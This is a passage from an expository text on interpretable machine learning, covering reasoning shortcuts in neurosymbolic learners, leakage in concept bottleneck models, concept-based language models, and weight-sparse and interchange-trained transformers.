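| 0 as 0, 1 as 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| 0 as 1, 1 as 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Both as 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Both as 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |

A network that inverts every bit satisfies the rule and gets every label right, so more examples of the same kind can't correct it. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, a solution that satisfies the given knowledge and labels but assigns the wrong meanings to the concepts. Inversion would fail if the rule were addition, because the network would read two zeros as two ones and get a sum of 2 instead of 0.

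Marconato and colleagues state the condition in general terms. Let g be the true values of the concepts in an example and α(g) the values that the network assigns to them. Let β be the function that computes a label from concept values according to the rules. A map α other than the identity is a shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is one less than the number of maps the network can learn that satisfy this condition, because one of those maps is correct. This count covers networks that always assign the same values to the same true concepts. A network can also mix several shortcuts by spreading its probabilities over them.

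The number of shortcuts grows with the number of concept combinations that share a label. If M combinations share one, a network that reads all the concepts together can map each of them to any of the M without changing the label, which gives Mᴹ possible maps. For the car, three of the four combinations of red light and pedestrian mean "stop", so 3³ = 27 maps fit the labels, and 26 of them are shortcuts. For the exclusive-or, a network that reads both images together has 2² × 2² = 16 maps that fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

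*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, which allow two concepts to be swapped without violating any constraint. Developers can check for shortcuts before training. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task has and a procedure that tests whether the constraints allow only the intended meanings.

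A shortcut may do no harm to someone who needs only the labels, but it matters when people read the concepts or use them for something else. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights stops correctly, but it gives a red light as the reason. If engineers then use the same network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for `pedestrian` would not help, because it relies on the same faulty concept.

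### How often shortcuts occur

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested whether networks learn shortcuts when the data include every combination of concepts. They used DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, the last of which score rules with a logic that allows statements to be partly true. The tasks were adding two handwritten digits and determining whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. For each system and task, they collected 30 networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly.

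All the networks learned a shortcut on the bits, and between 83% and 100% did on the digits, depending on the system. When the networks had to process each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

The result for three bits doesn't carry over to two. Inverting three bits always changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so an inverted reading would give the wrong labels. Inverting two bits doesn't change the labels, so the inverted reading remains possible even when the images are separated.

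Separation can also fail when the data are incomplete. In another test, the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, always two even digits or two odd ones. A network could then read even digits as odd ones and the reverse while getting every sum right. All the networks processed the digits separately. The table shows how well they identified the digits, on a scale from 0 to 100 (the F₁ score, which counts both missed and false identifications):

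| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both, and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The entropy penalty encourages a network to use all the digits about equally often, and reconstruction requires it to redraw the image from its concepts. Scores for the sums ranged from 82 to almost 100 in these tests. With nothing added, the network trained with semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, so nobody could have detected its failure on the digits from its sums alone.

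Neither the entropy penalty nor reconstruction would rule out an inverted network in the two-bit task, because such a network uses both values as often as a correct one does and loses no information about the image.

### Ruling shortcuts out

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy. In the two-bit task, labelling a few images with their bits rules out inversion if the same network reads both images. With more concepts, developers may need labels for every combination, and each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. They can get labels from a large pretrained model instead of people, but such models also misidentify basic concepts.

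A network can sometimes learn the intended concepts without concept labels if its training examples are better chosen. Suppose it learns from two sums of handwritten digits, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, respectively, and still get both sums right. Including 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 in the training examples leaves only the correct reading, because the first new sum fixes the value of 5 and the other sums then fix the rest.

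Developers can also train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. In the 2023 study, networks that learned only to add three pairs of digits scored zero on identifying the digits, and those that learned only to multiply them scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned both tasks scored between 98 and 100.

Whether sums and products together force the correct reading of the digits depends on the examples. With the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets both the sums and the products right, because order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication. This contradicts the claim in Marconato and colleagues' overview that only the correct reading gives the right answers for these pairs. Asking whether the first digit is larger than the second would expose the swap.

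Developers can sometimes add a rule, such as one requiring that red and green lights never appear together. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will then violate the rule whenever a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light. This works only if the training data include such scenes. Adding rules can't help with digits, because nobody can add constraints to arithmetic without changing the task.

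The remedies work less well on real driving scenes. Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on a driving data set with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, especially those for left turns. The August 2026 version of the overview lists four remedies tried on this data set, including concept labels, and none prevented all shortcuts.

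Developers who can't rule out a shortcut can try to detect it by training several networks and comparing the concepts they learn. In the two-bit task, some networks will probably read an image as 0 and others will read it as 1, although all give the right labels. This disagreement is a reason not to trust the bits, but it doesn't show which reading is correct. Agreement isn't proof either, because if each of five networks is equally likely to learn either reading, all five will agree one time in 16.

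A single network may be unable to express this uncertainty. If it treats the bits as independent and gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability that they differ is also 0.5. To get the labels right, the network has to commit to one reading.

### Fixed definitions and learned concepts

A correct rule in familiar words doesn't determine what a network's concepts mean. Marconato and colleagues suggest that people expect names to match meanings because they do in logic programs. A programmer who writes `pedestrian` in a logic program also supplies its facts or definition. In a network trained only on the answers "stop" and "go", the name only labels one of the outputs, and the network can learn to use that output for anything that produces the right answers.

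An ILP primitive with an explicit definition keeps its meaning during learning. When MIPlain learned to play Noughts and Crosses, it could use or omit `number_of_pairs` but could not change how the predicate counts. If the task had required a different count, MIPlain would have had to find another rule or fail, and a person could have seen either result. The definition may be wrong from the start, but a reader can check it. A neural classifier also stays the same if developers stop training it before rule learning begins, but a reader still can't look up what it responds to.

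The meanings become even less certain when a system learns the rules and the concepts together. Suppose the label is 1 only if both images show a 1. With this rule fixed, a network that inverts the bits fails, because it gives two zeros the label 1. If the system may also learn the rule, it can invert the bits and learn this instead:

`both(A,B) :- not(one(A)), not(one(B)).`

The program gets every label right, but its rule looks wrong to anyone who knows the task. Correcting only the rule would make the answers wrong, because the mistake is in what the network recognises as `one`.

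## Making a network predict through named concepts

Developers who label the concepts in their training data can also build a concept bottleneck, a layer with one unit for each named concept. The network's final prediction may depend only on that layer. Researchers built such models as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resize one layer of a modern network to have one unit per concept, then train each unit to match its concept.

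### From photograph to concepts to species

Koh and colleagues worked on identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They also worked on grading arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs.

Here is a small version of the bird task, with three species and two concepts. The first part of the network looks at the photograph and gives each concept a score from 0 to 1. The final layer combines the two scores, and the species with the highest total wins:

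```
goldfinch =  2 × yellow_body + 2 × black_wings − 1
warbler   =  2 × yellow_body − 2 × black_wings + 1
crow      = −2 × yellow_body + 2 × black_wings + 1
```

Suppose the photograph shows a goldfinch whose black wings are hard to see. The network gives black wings a score of only 0.2 and answers "warbler". A birdwatcher who sees the score can change it to 1, and the final layer recalculates:

| | Yellow body | Black wings | Goldfinch | Warbler | Crow |
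|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own scores | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **2.4** | −0.4 |
| After the correction | 0.9 | 1 | **2.8** | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Koh and colleagues call correcting a predicted concept an intervention. They simulated it by replacing predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale from 0 to 3. An intervention changes the model's answer, but it doesn't show what would happen to the patient if the concept itself changed. Swelling may help a model recognise arthritis even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the disease.

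Developers can train the two parts of the network in three ways. In joint training, they minimise a single loss:

total loss = species loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get in training. In sequential training, developers first train the network to predict the concepts, then train the final layer on the predicted scores. In independent training, they train the final layer on the true concept labels, and it receives predicted scores only when the model is in use.

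| | Bird species wrong | Error in x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays. On the birds, the joint model came closest to the ordinary network's accuracy, and Koh and colleagues note that joint training can change the concepts to improve the final prediction.

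### How a score can carry more than its concept

Concept labels are used to train a network to give a high score when a concept is present and a low score when it is absent. The score can also carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network has to tell crows from ravens, half the photographs show each, and the only concept is "black plumage". Both birds are black, so if the network is right well over half the time, the score must be carrying information other than whether the plumage is black.

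1. Both birds are black, so the true concept says nothing about the species. A final layer that used only this concept would have to guess, and its loss would be 0.69.
2. The first part of the network sees the whole photograph, including the raven's heavier bill. It gives crows a score of 0.51 for black plumage and ravens 0.57.
3. A reader who counts every score above 0.5 as "present" sees two black birds. By this standard, the concept is right every time.
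4. The final layer calculates 100 × score − 54, which is −3 for crows and 3 for ravens. It now identifies every bird with 95% confidence, and the species loss falls to 0.05.

The concept loss penalises these uncertain scores, by 0.67 for crows and 0.56 for ravens. But Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for their joint bird model, and at that setting the concept loss adds only 0.006 to the total, so joint training strongly favours leakage here. A larger λ would push both scores towards 1, say to 0.95 and 0.99, but the final layer could magnify this smaller difference too.

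Leakage also spoils interventions. If a birdwatcher confirms that a crow is black by raising the score for "black" from 0.51 to 1, the final layer computes 46 and wrongly predicts "raven" with near certainty.

An ILP system can't make up for a missing concept in this way, because its defined predicates keep their meanings during learning.

### Early demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained x-ray models with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts (0.42), so their single score carried more information about the grade than the concept's true value did.

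Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects an output. On the bird photographs, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. The researchers caution that saliency methods may not suit this purpose. The labels may also explain the result, because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a network could get the leg colour right by recognising the species from its head.

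Leakage can occur even when the two networks are trained separately. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Neither concept was ever true of an image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The "is a 4" score, for example, depends on how closely an image resembles a 4, and a 9 resembles a 4 more than a 0 does.

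In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck had only two of them. Those two determine the label when they agree, but when they differ, the label depends on the third. Predicting from the two alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third concept through the scores for the other two.

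### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, since the crow and raven scores were both on the correct side of 0.5. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a predicted score reveals about the label with how much the true concept does. Their concepts-task leakage score for one concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

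Here y is the label, c the true concept and ĉ the predicted score. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much of that uncertainty a concept or score removes. In the crow and raven example, the true concept removes none of it and the score removes all of it, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison for the information one concept gives about another.

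Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that looked equally good. In one pair, both models identified every concept and label correctly on images of simple coloured shapes. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model was still as accurate as a final layer trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

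These measures need careful use. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a similar measure and find, mainly from tests on synthetic data, that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. A low score can also mislead. In a comparison of four designs in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck had an average CTL of 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, had 0.098. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

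A model that bypasses its concepts should react less when someone sets them by hand, whether correctly or incorrectly, so *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests models with both kinds of intervention. If you tell a bird classifier that a crow is yellow and it still answers "crow", it probably isn't relying on the colour.

### Closing the leak

Hard concepts are the simplest remedy. The final layer receives only a 0 or a 1 for each concept, so crows and ravens both arrive as "black plumage: 1" and the difference disappears. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models with hard concepts and independent training. Independent training matters because a final layer trained on predicted concepts can also learn from the network's mistakes. If the network often wrongly gives ravens a hooked beak, "black with a hooked beak" becomes a code for ravens. Mahinpei and colleagues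 found that even meaningless hard concepts, defined at random, can together carry a surprising amount of information about the data.

Another remedy gives the extra information its own path, called a side channel, in the hope that the named concepts will then not carry it. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this by adding an unlabelled unit to the model that lacked its third concept. The unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the other two. Koh and colleagues point out that a side channel also weakens interventions, because it may contain its own version of the concept that a user has just corrected. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) classes side channels themselves as a form of leakage.

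Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty to the loss instead. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the unit's value towards 3 whenever the concept is present and towards −3 whenever it is absent. Any difference between crows and ravens then costs something, even though both are on the correct side. To test the penalty, they deliberately left properties out of the concept list and measured how much the units still revealed about them, as a percentage of the uncertainty about those properties:

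| | Robot-arm images: leakage | Robot-arm images: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Light penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the robot-arm images, the network had to identify an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about it. Nearly all of the standard bottleneck's accuracy therefore came from leakage, and that accuracy disappeared when the penalty removed the leakage. On the birds, the standard bottleneck revealed as much about the missing properties as a network with no concepts at all. The strong penalty lowered accuracy there by about four percentage points and still left some leakage.

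### Whether readable concepts cost accuracy

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often don't have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model, particularly when each column of the data already has a clear meaning. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that American courts have used. Her argument rests partly on the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest possible. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The dementia study is consistent with her argument, because FOCL could satisfy all the doctors' constraints without losing accuracy.

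The two perfect shape models also support Rudin, since the one without leakage was just as accurate, but its concept list was complete. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the bird concepts, a final layer trained on the true values of the rest reached only 83.6%. If a bottleneck model does clearly better than this on the same data, the extra accuracy must come from something other than the listed concepts. Even if a huge number of models are equally accurate at that higher level, none of them relies on the named concepts alone.

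The x-ray results don't contradict this. Radiologists assign the arthritis grade by looking at factors like the ten in the list, and the true values of all ten predict it with an error of only 0.16. Few tasks come with such a list. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model encodes clues about spread in its value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

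Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers on the true concepts before building a bottleneck. If even the most flexible classifier does badly, the list of concepts is incomplete. Developers can then collect more concepts, accept lower accuracy, or let information bypass the concepts, though a bypass makes the concepts a less reliable guide to the prediction. In their experiments, incomplete lists increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. A final layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, so making that layer easier to read can make the concepts less trustworthy.

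The loss in accuracy also depends on the test. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%, because the ordinary network had relied more on the backgrounds, which no longer matched the species.

### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

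Concepts can also expose a bad strategy. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game-playing agents called SCoBots. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards such as points. A SCoBot chooses its moves in three steps:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size.
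2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed.
3. A decision tree selects an action from these values. Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network for this step and then convert it into a tree.

With some guidance from the researchers, SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks on all nine Atari games tested. In Pong, one of the games, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of an agent trained without guidance, they found that it positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, and the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 0.99.

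Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of the SCoBot and of ordinary deep networks dropped to the level of random play. Saliency-style maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy. But the maps showed only where the networks were sensitive, not how they used that information. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, the resulting agents could play both versions of the game.

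The concepts in this study were unusually safe from leakage. The distance between two paddles comes from a formula, so training can't give it a second meaning. The objects came almost without error from the game's memory, not from a trained recognition network. When Delfosse and colleagues simulated imperfect recognition by hiding 5% of the objects and shifting positions by a few pixels, versions that kept the neural network in the last step did noticeably worse on only one game. Those errors were random, so the test doesn't show the effect of leakage, which is systematic. The researchers also read the trees themselves, so the study doesn't measure how easily other people would find the problem.

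### Language models with concept layers

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to text. Its system, CB-LLM, can classify film reviews as positive or negative. ChatGPT first writes a list of concepts for each class, 208 in all. A second model scores how similar each review is to each concept, and the concept layer learns to predict these scores. A simple final layer then predicts the class.

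Sun and colleagues report that CB-LLM reaches 94.1% accuracy on the film reviews, against 94.6% for an ordinary language model. On a larger set of business reviews, CB-LLM did slightly better than the ordinary model (98.1% against 97.8%). But these figures depend on a step called automatic concept correction, without which accuracy on the film reviews is 90.1%. The step sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the review. If ChatGPT lists "dull plot" under negative reviews, for example, a positive review that complains about a dull plot but praises the acting gets a zero for "dull plot". The training labels therefore contain information about the review's class, and a layer that learns them perfectly will leak that information through its concept scores.

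Sun and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the texts that most strongly activated a unit matched its name, and to choose which of two models gave better explanations. CB-LLM's average rating was 1.5 times that of earlier methods. Such ratings can't rule out leakage, because a unit can respond most strongly to reviews about dull plots and still carry other information about the class.

A version of CB-LLM also generates text, which needs far more information than any list of concepts contains. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), this version has an unlabelled pathway beside the concept layer, and its training is meant to remove concept information from that pathway. The pathway is a side channel, so a reader who sees only the named concepts sees only part of what determines the next word.

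The company Guide Labs has tried the approach on a larger scale with Steerling-8B, a language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In its February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company says the model can trace every token it writes to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to its training data, and that it performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times more data. Guide Labs' June technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), claims that capability and interpretability improve together as models grow, though these results, like those in the announcement, are the developer's own.

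In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs also says that its design forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. Some of these concepts had no names during training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands that the model was never explicitly trained to learn and that researchers identified afterwards, including one for British spelling. Guide Labs' software page also lists a "small correction term" among the model's outputs. If this term affects the next token, it is another side channel, and its importance depends on how much accuracy the model loses without it.

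A related objection, from a post about *Steerling-8B* on the forum LessWrong, is that training a layer to match labelled concepts could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts have little effect on its decisions. The post reports no experiment. Outside researchers could test the objection by giving the concepts false values, then switching off the unlabelled concepts and the correction term, and measuring how the predictions change each time. Guide Labs has released the finished model, which is enough for these tests, but not the code for training a new one with a different list of concepts.

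## Constraining a network's internal structure

A concept bottleneck needs labelled concepts, and labelling takes time and expertise. It would be easier if a network could learn the concepts people use from unlabelled data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Some researchers supply these assumptions by constraining the network's structure. They restrict its operations, limit its connections, or train parts of it to behave like steps in a human-written program.

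### Why unlabelled data don't select human concepts

Suppose a program draws discs from two hidden numbers, z₁ for size and z₂ for brightness. The two are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A network sees only the pictures and has to find numbers that could have produced them. It could find z₁ and z₂, but it could equally well find these:

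u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

On a graph of z₁ against z₂, this turns the axes by 45 degrees. The new numbers, u₁ and u₂, each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for these distributions means they are independent. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one. A second program could start from u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation in its decoder (the part that turns hidden numbers into pictures), and draw the same discs as the first program, each just as often.

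Suppose two programs can draw the same pictures of discs. The first has one input for size and one for brightness. In the second, raising u₁ makes a disc larger and brighter, and raising u₂ makes it smaller and brighter. Even an unlimited supply of pictures isn't enough to tell which program drew them, so the pictures give no reason to prefer size and brightness over these mixtures.

The example is simple because two independent normal variables look the same from every angle, but Locatello and colleagues prove the theorem for any set of independent continuous factors. There are always infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that every new number depends on every old one and the distribution stays the same.

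They also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven data sets with six settings and 50 random starting points each. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the good networks without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data, which may favour the right solution, so unsupervised learning may still succeed on particular data. As with the grandparent examples, the learner needs a bias that suits the data.

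### Transformers that convert into code

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, divides text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Each layer adds to these lists, and components called attention heads copy information between positions. In an ordinary transformer, many components write to the same numbers, so it is hard to follow one piece of information through the network.

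Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict a transformer so that a computer can convert it into Python code. Each variable has its own place in the list of numbers passed between layers, and later layers can't overwrite it. Each attention head reads fixed variables and follows an exact matching rule. During training, the network learns probabilities for the possible variables and rules, much as ∂ILP learns weights for candidate rules. After training, the researchers keep only the most probable choices.

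In one of their tasks, the network reads a string such as `a1b2b2a` and has to give the number that followed the last letter when it appeared before, which here is 1. The learned program uses two heads:

1. At every position, the first head copies the preceding token, so the position of the 1 now also holds an "a".
2. At the final "a", the second head finds the position that holds a copied "a" and outputs the number there.

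This program got every test case right. On seven other tasks, such as reversing or sorting a string, the learned programs reached over 99% accuracy on five, with strings of at most 8 or 16 tokens. Accuracy fell with longer strings and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting the programs were more than 50 percentage points behind ordinary transformers. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training, because it fails to find perfect programs that people can write for many of these tasks.

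People supply the kinds of operation, as they supply metarules to Metagol, but don't have to supply concepts. By construction, the Python program computes exactly what the network computes. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) cites a tool that translates such programs into logical formulas so a computer can verify them.

The programs are less impressive to read. One that sorts short strings has about 300 lines, and a separate table of weights combines their results. One of its heads looks for a 1 when the program fills the first two positions and for a 4 when it fills the third to the sixth. Each rule is simple, but a reader has to combine many of them to tell whether the program sorts correctly. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive".

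They also trained a two-layer network to find names of people, places and organisations in news articles. It achieved an F₁ score of 76.1, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. The program sorts words into numbered groups. One group, `V03`, includes "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", and a word that follows one of these is more likely to be a place. Like an invented predicate in ILP, the group has an exact definition but no meaningful name.

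### Limiting the number of connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, keep a transformer's usual operations but remove most of its connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They specify how many connections the network may have but not what any part of it should represent. They expect a neuron with few connections to be easier to understand, because the limit on connections makes it hard for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

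They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes and connections, called a circuit, that still did the task well. They removed every other node by fixing it at its average value. They compared these circuits with circuits in dense models, which are ordinary networks with almost no zero weights. When the sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections.

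The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing quote.

Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Reading the circuit therefore led people to predict that it would treat a long nested list as flat. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

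Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each still took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If the total size stays the same, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

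They have therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of quote. They describe these results as preliminary.

### Whether small circuits are faithful

Gao and colleagues also tested removing only the circuit and keeping the rest of the model, which then did much worse at the task. They warn that fixing nodes at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness. With most of its nodes fixed this way, a network may be in a state that no real input produces, and the circuit could work differently there. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates their main results but presents evidence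 that the circuits don't match the model's real computations.

A circuit may also be only one of several ways the model reaches an answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits of 20 neurons in a small model that continues simple stories. For 14 of 16 prompts, the circuit alone gave the right word at least 95% of its usual probability. Removing the circuit reduced that probability at least fivefold for only 11 of them. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, which suggests that other parts of the model, which someone reading only the circuit would miss, supported the same word.

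Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit as imposing sparsity during training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), removing 70% of the weights from a trained image model made its circuits slightly larger, from about 20% to 21% of the nodes. The pruned model was far less sparse than OpenAI's models, though, so the difference in results may not be due to when the sparsity was imposed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in models trained to be sparse can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models.

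### Training a network to follow a human-written model

With weight sparsity, people can't decide in advance what a given neuron will represent. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced, lets them do so. People write a causal model, which here means a small program with named intermediate variables, and assign each variable to a group of units in the network. Training then repeats these steps:

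1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of the assigned units.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but replace the activations of those units with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same replacement in the causal model and calculate what the answer should now be.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's answer closer to that one.

If C is the causal model, N the network, V a variable and U its assigned units, the loss is

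L = Σ error(C(b, V from s), N(b, U from s)), over pairs of base inputs b and source inputs s.

A small network, adapted from Geiger and colleagues, shows why correct answers aren't enough. It has to decide whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

Answer "yes" if h₁ + h₂ > 1

The network gives the correct output for all four possible inputs. h₁ should stand for x₁ in the causal model, and h₂ for x₂. With (0,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, replacing the base's first value with the source's makes both values 1, so the causal model outputs "yes". But the network adds h₁ = 0.45 from the source to h₂ = 0.50 from the base, gets 0.95 and outputs "no".

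Of the 32 possible replacements, the network gets 26 right, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. One training step raises this to 100%, but h₁ still depends slightly on x₂, with a weight of 0.05. A network can therefore pass the test despite leakage that is too small to change an answer.

Geiger and colleagues also used a task with four handwritten digits in a square. The top left digit determines which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. Suppose the top left digit is 2 and the bottom left digit is 8. If the units for the top left digit receive activations from an image of a 6, the answer should change from the top right digit to the bottom left digit, 8. In the test, digits appeared in positions where the network had not seen them during training.

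| Training | Correct answers | Correct after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus predicting each digit from its units | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| With extra examples made by swapping images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention, plus predicting each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange intervention, without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

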